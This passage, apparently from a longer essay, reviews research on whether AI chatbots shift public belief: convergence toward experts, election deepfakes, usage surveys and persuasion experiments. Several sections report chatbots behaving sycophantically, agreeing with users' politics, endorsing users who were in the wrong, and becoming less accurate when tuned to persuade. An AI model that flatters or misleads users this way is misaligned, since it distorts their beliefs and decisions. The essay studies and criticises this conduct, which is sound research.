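*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises uniform AI output but grants that uniformity is not a problem in itself. If everyone abandons a dozen bad theories for one good one, beliefs become less varied and more accurate. Some researchers expect this result from AI that draws people towards expert opinion. Even in Peterson's model, the AI cuts both tails equally, so the average of the public's picture stays correct.

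Narrowness causes false belief when people take the part they see for the whole. Someone who had seen only Peterson's middle samples would conclude that extreme cases never occur, and would underestimate the risk of a rare flood or side effect. Narrowness can also shift the average if the missing material lies mostly on one side. Wright and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they compared the models' claims about eight countries, made in response to English prompts, with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and did not reflect the local ones significantly more for any. Where English and local accounts of a war or a politician disagree, readers everywhere would move towards the English one, whether or not it is right.

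The loss of learning affects drift differently, by letting errors last longer. Suppose 1,000 new errors enter common belief each year, and people who check things remove half of the existing errors each year. The number of errors settles at 2,000, because people then remove 1,000 a year, as many as arrive. Now suppose accurate AI halves the number of new errors to 500, but people check so much less that they remove only an eighth of the existing ones each year. The number then settles at 4,000, twice as many as before, even though half as many new errors arrive. For this to count as drift, the surviving errors would also have to lean in the same direction, as they might if everyone had learned them from the same few models.

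## The view that AI draws public belief towards expert opinion

People who don't ask an AI still have to ask someone, and the alternative may be less accurate. A hotel guest who doesn't ask the receptionist about the station might instead ask a man in the bar who has strong opinions about the railway company and wrongly tells everyone that the trains stopped running years ago. The receptionist is a better source than he is, even if the receptionist understates the walk by a few minutes.

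On this view, chatbots improve public belief because they replace worse sources, especially social media. Their answers tend to follow expert opinion, so people who use them move towards the experts and therefore towards one another. If so, AI reverses drift on most questions. There is fairly good evidence that people learn true things from chatbots, but only weak evidence that chatbots bring people's beliefs closer together.

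### Technocratising and converging

The philosopher Dan Williams makes this case in his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion". In passages quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams calls social media a "democratising" technology because it let people publish without the approval of editors and experts. This gave more influence to popular ideas that elites had marginalised, including conspiracy theories and quack science. He describes language models as a "technocratising" force that moves influence back to experts.

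Williams sees a precedent in a proposal by the journalist Walter Lippmann. About a century ago, Lippmann argued that the modern world was too large for anyone to know at first hand, and proposed "intelligence bureaus" to assemble the facts and explain them to citizens and officials. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams thinks commercial chatbots now do this job in a form Lippmann could not have imagined.

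The writer Dylan Matthews, whose argument Williams builds on, calls language models a "converging" technology because they give everyone a similar picture of the world, as television did in the mid-twentieth century. Mewayz's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence*, a repost of an article by the journalist Eric Levitz, recounts Matthews's opening example. Elon Musk had claimed that Renée Good, a Minnesota woman killed by an immigration agent in January 2026, had "tried to run people over". Someone on X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, whether the video supported this. Grok contradicted Musk, agreeing with mainstream news organisations and other chatbots.

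Convergence means that people's beliefs get closer together, which can happen even if they converge on a mistake, whereas technocratising means that their beliefs move towards expert opinion.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, makes a more limited forecast. In an October 2026 talk, reported in *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), he predicted that people will ask chatbots virtually all straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office. People also distrusted Wikipedia at first. Narayanan thinks the change could come within a decade but considers it neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable, and he expects journalists to continue handling contested questions.

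### Why a chatbot might side with the experts

One reason is that developers train models on textbooks, journals and reference works as well as on forums, and many chatbots now search for documents before they answer. Another is financial, as Williams argues that a company selling expert-level intelligence would damage its product by making it partisan or unreliable, and would also risk lawsuits. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that developers build first for businesses, where lawyers and bankers need correct answers, and that the public benefits from models built to meet that need.

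The other reasons concern how people receive the answers. A leaflet on vaccine safety covers the questions its writers expected, whereas a chatbot can respond to one person's particular worry for as long as that person wants. Experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories give this some support. People may also find it less humiliating to concede a point to a machine than to someone who seems to look down on them.

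Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested something close to this last idea. About 800 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where most outsiders would have blamed them. They read a reply that either took their side or didn't, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The label made no significant difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right. This is a weak test, because people have little pride at stake in an imaginary quarrel. Glickman and Sharot's participants did give way more often to answers labelled as an AI's, but they were judging faces and had no position to defend.

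The commercial argument is incomplete, because pleasing the user also makes money. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A company that sells one model to everybody therefore has reason to make it both accurate and pleasing. The incentive for accuracy is probably the stronger one where customers can discover a mistake, as a lawyer does when a judge can't find a case the chatbot supplied. A customer who asks who was to blame for an argument may never find out that the answer was wrong.

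### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect in a *Financial Times* column of 28 March 2026. The column covered 61 policy questions, and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that it drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American political opinion. Burn-Murdoch concluded that the chatbots he studied nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. He found ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek to be centre-left and Grok centre-right.

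No members of the public talked to the chatbots. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), describes the method. A language model played the users. Half of these simulated users had instructions about what to believe, based on the survey, and half did not. After each discussion, Burn-Murdoch calculated the user's new opinion as

new opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's response

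If this description is right, the formula made convergence almost certain. Put opinions on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right), and suppose a chatbot always answers −2. A user at 10 moves to 7.6 and a user at −10 moves to −8.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 16. If the chatbot instead panders by shifting its answer nine-tenths of the way towards each user's opinion, the users end at 9.76 and −9.84. The gap still shrinks, to 19.6, so the pandering chatbot counts as a moderating influence. Under this formula, a chatbot can make someone more extreme only by taking a more extreme position than theirs.

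Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the 20 per cent shift. Burn-Murdoch justified it with an experiment on persuasion that involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Rosen-Birch points out that the chatbots in that study were instructed to persuade, unlike ordinary chatbots, and that its results don't support a standard shift of 20 per cent. He also objects that nobody has shown that a language model playing a user changes its stated views as a person would, and that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy.

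The column's findings about the chatbots may still hold despite these objections, since the four models did produce the responses that Burn-Murdoch placed on the scale. But the models do not all lean the same way. If conservatives chose Grok and liberals chose ChatGPT, each group might become more moderate without the two ever reaching the same views.

Moderate opinion is also not the same as expert opinion, although the column's subheading, quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), mentions them together. Experts on vaccine safety do not take a position halfway between people who trust vaccines and people who fear them. A chatbot that always looked for the middle position would sometimes lead people away from the evidence.

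### Six chatbots and 65 policy proposals

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment with real people that compared the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens give their views on some policies. They then read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, before giving their views again. Their second answers suggest what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter.

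Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, clean energy, voting rules and chatbot design. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Conversations on the assigned topics lasted ten minutes on average, and 44 per cent of the people who had them said they had changed their views on something.

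The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was statistically significant for the proposals about chatbots and for those about American politics, but it did not appear among people who had discussed travel. The six models had about the same influence on opinions, even though participants liked some far more than others and GPT-5 scored poorly for accuracy and enjoyment.

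Opinions did not converge after the chatbot conversations. Their standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.10 to 0.11, though not clearly by more than in the travel group. In the deliberative polls it had fallen by 0.13. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink with the chatbots either, whereas it had shrunk by 0.31 in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible explanation, since a chatbot is more likely than a stranger with opposite politics to tell you what you want to hear, but they did not test this.

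The experiment offers some indirect support for the technocratising argument and none for the converging one. Opinion moved roughly as it does when people have balanced information and time to argue, which is encouraging if deliberation makes people wiser. But the comparison can't show that anyone moved towards the truth, because there is no correct answer to whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month.

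### Learning facts from a chatbot or a search engine

Questions with correct answers are a better test. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

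People came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less on the topics they had researched. The improvement was almost the same for chatbot users as for search users, whichever chatbot they used. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the two tasks, and search users spent about 20.

In a second trial with 1,711 people, those who used a version of GPT-4o instructed to support whatever they already believed learned as much as those who used the ordinary version. This surprising result is the best evidence against the fear that sycophancy makes people misinformed. It may be because the model still gave correct facts, but presented them agreeably.

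Other experiments suggest the same. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found that Americans learned roughly as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. In *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, some California voters used a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 referendums, while others used the guide itself. The chatbot group did better on in-depth questions and was less overconfident.

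These results should reassure anyone who expected chatbots to mislead voters with hallucinations, but they support the optimists less, because a search engine did just as well in the larger trials. In the UK trial, researching the topics also moved people towards progressive opinions by the same amount with either tool, so that shift came from looking things up rather than from AI in particular. The optimists' claim is about people who use a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed, and none of these trials had a group that spent the time on social media. Participants also researched topics the experimenters assigned, whereas a person who thinks they already know the truth about immigration may never ask a chatbot about it.

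### Chatbots that side with the user

When people do raise such subjects, the answer may depend on who is asking. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok by having language models play users with different politics, who hinted at their views without stating an ideology. In conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbots moved towards the user's starting view 60 to 90 per cent of the time. They also recommended different news sources to different users and stated the same facts with different levels of confidence. The effect appeared early in a conversation and was strongest with users whose views were extreme.

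*AI Pandering* also uses artificial users, but the objection to them is weaker here than it is for Burn-Murdoch, who needed them to estimate how people's beliefs change. The paper uses them only to find out what a chatbot will tell someone, which doesn't require them to have beliefs. Its supplement also checks a collection of real conversations for part of the pattern, the adoption of the user's framing.

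Still, most real conversations with chatbots about politics are not arguments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined large collections of these conversations and found that seeking information, writing and handling documents made up 89.5 per cent of what users asked for. A request for help with a tax form, for example, gives a chatbot little opportunity to pander to the user's opinions.

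AI models often side with users who ask for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases in which the forum had decided that the user was in the wrong, and the models sided with the user in 51 per cent of them.

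In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right than those who had talked to a more critical one, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends.

### How agreement divides a population

Suppose two people think a coin lands heads either 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent of the time, and both give the first theory a 60 per cent chance. A sycophantic chatbot asks each of them which theory they have in mind, then invents a toss that supports it. If they believe the toss was real, a head raises their confidence in the first theory to 86 per cent and a tail lowers it to 27 per cent.

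*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* contains a short proof of what happens across a population of such people, who state each theory as often as their confidence in it would suggest. In this example the chatbot reports a head 56 per cent of the time, so average confidence after one toss is

0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27% ≈ 60%

which is where it began. It stays there however long the conversations last, whichever way the coin really leans. But individuals don't stay at 60 per cent. Each new toss pushes them further towards one theory, until about 60 per cent of the population is certain that the coin favours heads and 40 per cent is certain that it favours tails.

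Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tried this on 557 people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess and their confidence in it, received another set of three numbers from a chatbot, and guessed again, for three rounds in all. Most people start with something too narrow, such as "goes up by two". The chatbot, GPT-5.1, had different instructions for different groups:

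| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule (%) | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9 | +5.4 |

The chatbot given no instruction about which numbers to choose did as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Nothing it showed them was false, since 8, 10, 12 also fits the real rule, but it never showed them 2, 8, 14. The random numbers mostly didn't lead people to the answer either, but they made people realise they hadn't found it.

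This helps explain why the sycophantic chatbot did no harm in the UK trial. People in that trial were checking particular claims, and a correct fact was enough to settle each one. Players of the number game depended on the chatbot to choose which facts they saw. The game is abstract and took about five minutes, so we can't use it to estimate how much confidence people gain about things they care about.

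### More extreme and more polite on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in public debate. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, and scored each by how much its phrases resembled those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. They compared the change after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date a year earlier.

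After the release, liberal users wrote more like Democrats and conservative users more like Republicans. This was equivalent to moving a typical user on either side into the most partisan 30 per cent of that side. Meanwhile, the comments became less hostile, with a typical comment about as mild as the mildest fifth had been before.

Hostility fell even among the comments that looked human-written, so Wang and colleagues suggest that manners changed across the forum. They attribute the shift towards extremes to comments written with AI's help, which tended to echo the post they replied to. This echoing moderated disputes between the two sides but strengthened agreement within each, and the second effect was larger. The shift towards extremes was greatest among occasional users, whose writing showed more signs of AI.

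The evidence for that explanation is weak. Nobody knows which comments AI helped to write, so Wang and colleagues used detection software and counted the 30 per cent of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. That method labels 30 per cent of comments as AI-assisted however few people are using ChatGPT. They got similar results with cut-offs of 10 and 50 per cent, but the whole shift is still a lot to attribute to the first three months of a new product. The US midterm election three weeks before ChatGPT's release could also have contributed, since there was no midterm the year before, although they ran several checks to rule this out. In any case, the study measures how people wrote, and a person who gets help with a comment may sound more partisan without changing their beliefs.

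### Errors that scatter and errors that everyone shares

Sycophancy, unlike expert convergence, leaves the average belief unchanged. Suppose the hotel receptionist asks each guest how far they think the station is, and then agrees. A guest who guessed ten minutes and one who guessed thirty both set off sure of their guesses. Both may be wrong, but the average of all the guesses is the same as before. In the formula for the error of an average, this kind of agreement may widen the personal scatter *σ*, which averages out, but it adds nothing to the shared push *b*.

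So sycophancy alone is unlikely to cause epistemic drift, whatever harm it does to individuals, but there are two exceptions. If nearly everyone starts with the same misconception, a chatbot that agrees with them will make them surer of it. People may also want to hear the same thing. If two flatmates each ask a chatbot about their quarrel and each is told that the other is to blame, they will disagree more about the quarrel, but both will come to believe that they are less often in the wrong. When chatbots flatter everyone this way, the whole population's beliefs about themselves shift in the same direction.

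A chatbot that always repeats expert opinion makes people's beliefs vary less and replaces whatever error they shared with the experts' shared error. This is usually an improvement. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 70 per cent of the public has the right answer, and that experts are right on 95 of them. If everyone defers to the experts through a chatbot, the average person's score rises from 70 to 95. On the five questions the experts get wrong, the share of people with the right answer falls from 70 per cent to zero. If only half the public defers, it falls to 35 per cent, so most people no longer have the right answer.

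The example is unfair to experts, because the public seldom knows better than they do. It also assumes that chatbots report expert opinion faithfully. Roper objects that models also absorb popular prejudices from their training data, and that their owners are gatekeepers with no interest in holding the powerful to account. The single instruction that altered Grok's comments on abortion posts shows how easily an owner can change what a chatbot says. Chatbots also don't give every user the same answers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot answered questions about Vladimir Putin in English but declined them in Russian.

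More often, experts and the public are wrong together. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and so did their patients. Then Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors in Perth, Australia, found that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and standard treatment took about a decade to change. A chatbot that followed expert opinion would have spread the new explanation much faster once experts had accepted it. Until then, it would have given the old explanation to every patient, and to any young doctor who asked whether bacteria were worth looking for.

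## The view that AI is a minor cause of what people believe

Most of the hotel's guests never ask how far away the station is, because they walked from it when they arrived. Only a few hear the receptionist's answer, whether it is fifteen minutes or twenty-two, and some of them will trust their memory of the walk instead.

Sceptics doubt that AI misleads the public much, because people get most of their beliefs elsewhere, from family, party loyalty, habit and the news outlets they already follow. If the sceptics are right, AI would not bring the public much closer to expert opinion either. There is fairly good evidence that AI-generated falsehoods have had little effect on elections, but it has less bearing on the everyday answers that people ask AI for and trust.

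### Supply and demand for falsehood

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) made this case soon after ChatGPT's release, in reply to the fear that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

People who hold this view argue that demand, not supply, limits how much falsehood people consume. Before AI, the internet already held more false content than anyone could read, and a person who wanted a conspiracy theory could find one in seconds. Adding more would not reach people who don't look for it. The argument is weaker where false material used to be scarce. Few people would have bothered to invent a scandal about a candidate for a town council, but AI makes it easy to do so.

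Better quality may not help a propagandist much either. The Oxford Internet Institute notes in its summary of the paper that polish can conflict with other aims, such as seeming authentic. A shaky phone video may convince more people than a flawless one. Tailoring messages also requires data about each person and a way to reach them, which text generators did little to improve, and most people who receive a political message ignore it. Later experiments found that chatbots instructed to persuade can shift opinions, but the participants had agreed to sit through the conversation.

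People also resist messages that do get their attention. They tend to discount a stranger's claims, especially claims that contradict what they already think, and many of their opinions are hard to change because they are tied to political or religious identity. This resistance protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Anyone who dismisses the danger of AI propaganda because of it should also expect chatbots to have trouble talking people out of conspiracy theories.

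### AI in the elections of 2024 and 2026

The first large test came in 2024, when 72 countries with 3.7 billion eligible voters held elections (Schneier and Sanders, 2024, *The apocalypse that wasn't*). Six weeks before the US vote, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information, according to the think tank Brookings.

Some people used AI to try to influence voters in 2024. An article on Tech Policy Press describes calls to as many as 20,000 New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Donald Trump circulated an AI-generated picture of the singer Taylor Swift endorsing him, which Swift publicly corrected. But the same article reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed any results. Simon and Altay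 (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the year's evidence and concluded that the predicted effects had not appeared and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

"No significant evidence" can mean that researchers searched thoroughly and found nothing, or that they had little data to examine. Brookings thought the original alarm rested on very little evidence, but it also describes researchers as "still working in the dark" about AI and elections.

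The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns used far more AI. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of less than about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republicans placed 90 per cent of the 2026 advertisements. Yet Harvard's Ash Center, in a field report that Kotran quotes, knew of no standout case by late October in which deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, videos or recordings) had significantly misled a particular group of voters.

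After the vote, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported heavy Republican losses. James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won the Senate race in Texas.

An election result is a crude measure of an advertisement's effect, because the losing side might have lost by more without it. The spending also overstates the supply of falsehood, because campaigns also use the technology honestly. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a cloned voice to read out typed messages. The Ash Center's finding does count against the sudden, large-scale deception that many people had feared, but it could have missed smaller effects, since a fake that moved half a per cent of voters would probably not have become a standout case.

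Fakes can also do harm without fooling anyone. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt real material. Suppose 95 of every 100 political clips are genuine, and a wary voter dismisses 20 of the 100 at random. On average, that voter rejects 19 genuine clips and one fake. If people apply this doubt evenly, it doesn't push shared belief in any one direction, but it does if most of them doubt the same true thing.

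### How many people ask, and how far they trust the answers

Propagandists have to find an audience, but people come to chatbots by choice. How much those users matter depends partly on how many there are. Three recent reports from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, address this: Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), *Americans and AI 2026*; Van Green (2026), *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*; and Eddy (2026), *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*.

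| What US adults say they do | Share (%) | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77 | Eddy |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots at all | about 50 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots to search for information | about 40 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots every day | about 25 | Gottfried and colleagues |
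| Use chatbots to get news | 13 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8 | Van Green |

Sceptics can point to the figures at the bottom of the table, and their opponents to those at the top. The election figure comes from a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found in a May poll of registered voters that 15 per cent planned to ask a chatbot for political information. In a Pew poll that Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes, 1 per cent of Americans turned first to a chatbot for breaking news, while 36 per cent turned first to their preferred news organisation.

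The widest survey of news habits is the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year. Weekly use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. Only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source of news.

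While 37 per cent of people trust most news most of the time, only 20 per cent trust news from chatbots. But 44 per cent of chatbot users trust it, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. The survey can't show whether using chatbots creates trust or whether people who already trust them are more likely to try them. In either case, the people directly exposed to AI's errors trust chatbot news much more than the public as a whole does.

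Growth is also uneven. Press Gazette notes that the same survey found no rise in the UK or the US, although Pew's figures do show one in the US. The Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 9 per cent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and 75 per cent never did. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that use has since risen slightly. It also found that 57 per cent of the Americans who ever get news this way come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many users know that the answers can be wrong.

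Politics makes up a small part of what people ask AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found political content in 3.9 per cent of 4.30 million conversations. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an estimate by Jonathan Nagler of New York University that between 5 and 18 per cent of queries are political. Nagler used data from Grok and from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied about three-quarters of the 4.30 million. Most of those users wanted a plain fact, such as the date of the election, rather than advice on how to vote. Neither estimate comes from a random sample of users. Even a small share would be a large number of messages, since ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion a week by July 2025, and 3.9 per cent of that would be about 700 million.

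### An upper limit on the effect of election answers

These figures allow a rough limit on how far chatbots could have misled American adults about voting. For any one question,

share of adults misled ≤ share who ask × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers believed

Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI search summaries on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Bode and Groome report that most answers were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time. Taking the worse figure, and assuming that all 8 per cent of adults who used chatbots for election information asked the question and believed whatever they read,

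0.08 × 0.08 × 1 = 0.0064

or about one adult in 156. If users believed only a third of the wrong answers, it would be one in 470. Many advertisers would call that a failed campaign.

The limit is low partly because it assumes that errors are evenly spread, with each question answered wrongly 8 per cent of the time. Chatbots would get the same accuracy score if they answered 92 of every 100 questions correctly for everyone and the other 8 wrongly for everyone. On those 8 questions, the limit rises from 0.64 to 8 per cent of adults. Real errors probably fall between these two patterns. Greene found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese, for instance, so Spanish speakers get more than their share of wrong answers.

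The estimate also counts only people who chose to ask a chatbot. If the 60 per cent of adults who read AI search summaries all looked up the same question, and the summaries were wrong 8 per cent of the time, at most 4.8 per cent of adults would be misled, assuming the errors were spread evenly. Someone who believes a wrong answer may also pass it on to friends who never use AI. But some of these people would have picked up the same mistake from a website or a neighbour, so AI did not change what they believe. For elections, the direct effect on a typical question is therefore small, but multiplying averages can't rule out a large effect on a few questions.

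### The language of evidence in Congress

If AI is a minor cause, something else must explain why many people think public debate relies less on facts than it used to. Lewandowsky and Garcia use "epistemic drift" to mean a change in how people think one arrives at truth. They trace one such change to the 1970s, based on 8 million speeches in the US Congress between 1879 and 2022.

They began with two lists of words. One, with words such as "determine", "evidence" and "examine", stands for reliance on facts. The other, with words such as "feel", "guess" and "seem", stands for reliance on intuition. Counting these words would miss a speech that expressed the same attitude in different terms, so they used *embeddings*. An embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which a program derives from the company the word keeps in billions of words of text. "Ice" appears near "water"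 more often than near "fashion", and the numbers reflect this. Averaging the numbers over a list of words, or over a whole speech, gives one summary of its meaning. The evidence-minus-intuition score is then

EMI = cos(speech, evidence words) − cos(speech, intuition words)

where cos, the cosine, measures how closely two sets of numbers point in the same direction. A speech with a similarity of 0.5 to the evidence words and 0.3 to the intuition words would score 0.2. A negative score means that the speech is closer to the intuition words. One of the low-scoring speeches that Lewandowsky and Garcia print is by a senator whose ancestors had fought for the Stuart kings, and who concedes that "historically they were asses".

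The average score peaked in 1975–76 and then fell steadily, until speeches in 2020–22 relied mainly on the language of intuition. It fell in both chambers and both parties, most steeply among Republicans in the last few years. It also fell in nearly all of the 20 policy areas studied. International affairs was the exception, where the score did not peak in the 1970s and has declined almost continuously since the 1880s.

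In sessions with low scores, the parties were further apart in how they voted, and Congress was less productive. Income inequality also tended to be higher after low-scoring sessions, with the strongest link two sessions later. One possible explanation is that evidence-based debate leads to more legislation, which then lowers inequality, and that the delay is the time laws take to affect incomes.

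Lewandowsky and Garcia call that chain plausible but inconclusive, and say the direction of causation is unresolved for all these links. Many things about American life changed steadily after the 1970s, and any two of them will tend to correlate. In an experiment Lewandowsky and Garcia cite on a narrower point, people who replied to invented tweets on controversial subjects matched the style of the tweet, whether it emphasized sincerity or facts. So politicians' style can influence the public's style, at least in a single reply.

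The score measures language, and a speech full of references to reports and figures can still be false. It also describes members of Congress rather than the public, and their audience may have changed when the House of Representatives began televising its debates in 1979. But the decline began more than forty years before ChatGPT, which makes it hard to blame AI for politicians' loss of interest in evidence. AI could still have become an additional cause, but the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so we can't tell from them whether chatbots have since sped up the trend or slowed it.

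### Errors that nobody set out to spread

The main reply to the sceptics is that deepfakes and campaign advertisements are deliberate attempts to influence people, whereas epistemic drift would come mostly from ordinary use of AI. Hotel guests may well ignore a stranger in the bar who has a grudge against the railway, but they ask the receptionist about trains because they expect the receptionist to know.

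The demand argument applies poorly to such a question. Kotran's father, who takes several medicines for diabetes and high blood pressure, uses Gemini to check how drugs interact. Kotran tells the story to show how useful chatbots have become, and this may well be a good use. But if an answer were wrong, his father would have received a falsehood he had no wish to believe. Party loyalty would not lead him to reject it, and nobody would have needed his data to target him, since he asked the question himself.

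Some people remain wary of the news they get from chatbots. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. If their accounts are accurate, that is more than two in five chatbot news users. These users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to click through in order to verify something.

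However, these early users are unusually keen on news. Weekly use is 18 per cent among the most intensive news consumers and 7 per cent among people who follow the news once a day. As chatbots spread to people with less interest in news, checking may become less common. Search summaries already reach people who never decided to consult an AI. Lieb (2025) found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people who saw a summary were less likely to go on to other websites than people who didn't.

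Growing use therefore weakens the sceptics' claim that too few people are exposed for errors to matter. It does little to weaken their evidence about deepfakes, which held up through an election with thousands of times more spending on AI advertisements. For everyday facts, sceptics now have to argue that the errors are few, that they point in different directions, or that people would have made the same ones anyway. The last argument is often reasonable, because even a wrong search summary that most adults read makes no difference to what they believe if the web page they would otherwise have opened contained the same mistake.

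## Whether people accept AI falsehoods as readily as truths

An AI error changes what people believe only if they accept it. If false answers were much less convincing than true ones, people would reject most of them, and the errors would have little effect on shared beliefs even if everybody used chatbots. If people accept both about equally, the main protection is the AI's accuracy. Most experiments suggest they do, at least when they can't easily check an answer, although they are more careful about what they repeat in public.

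### More persuasive and less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies and the source of Burn-Murdoch's 20 per cent figure. In the experiment, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them of one side. It covered 707 issues and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims the chatbots had made. On a sample of messages, its accuracy scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

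The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. Huge models and messages tailored to each person increased persuasion less than many people had feared. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and personal information about the participant added less than 1.

Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27 per cent. The best instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "be as persuasive as you can". Post-training, the training that follows text prediction, raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. The most effective method used a reward model, like those in RLHF, to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion and choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small Llama model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level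 with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model chooses each reply (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
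| Further training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
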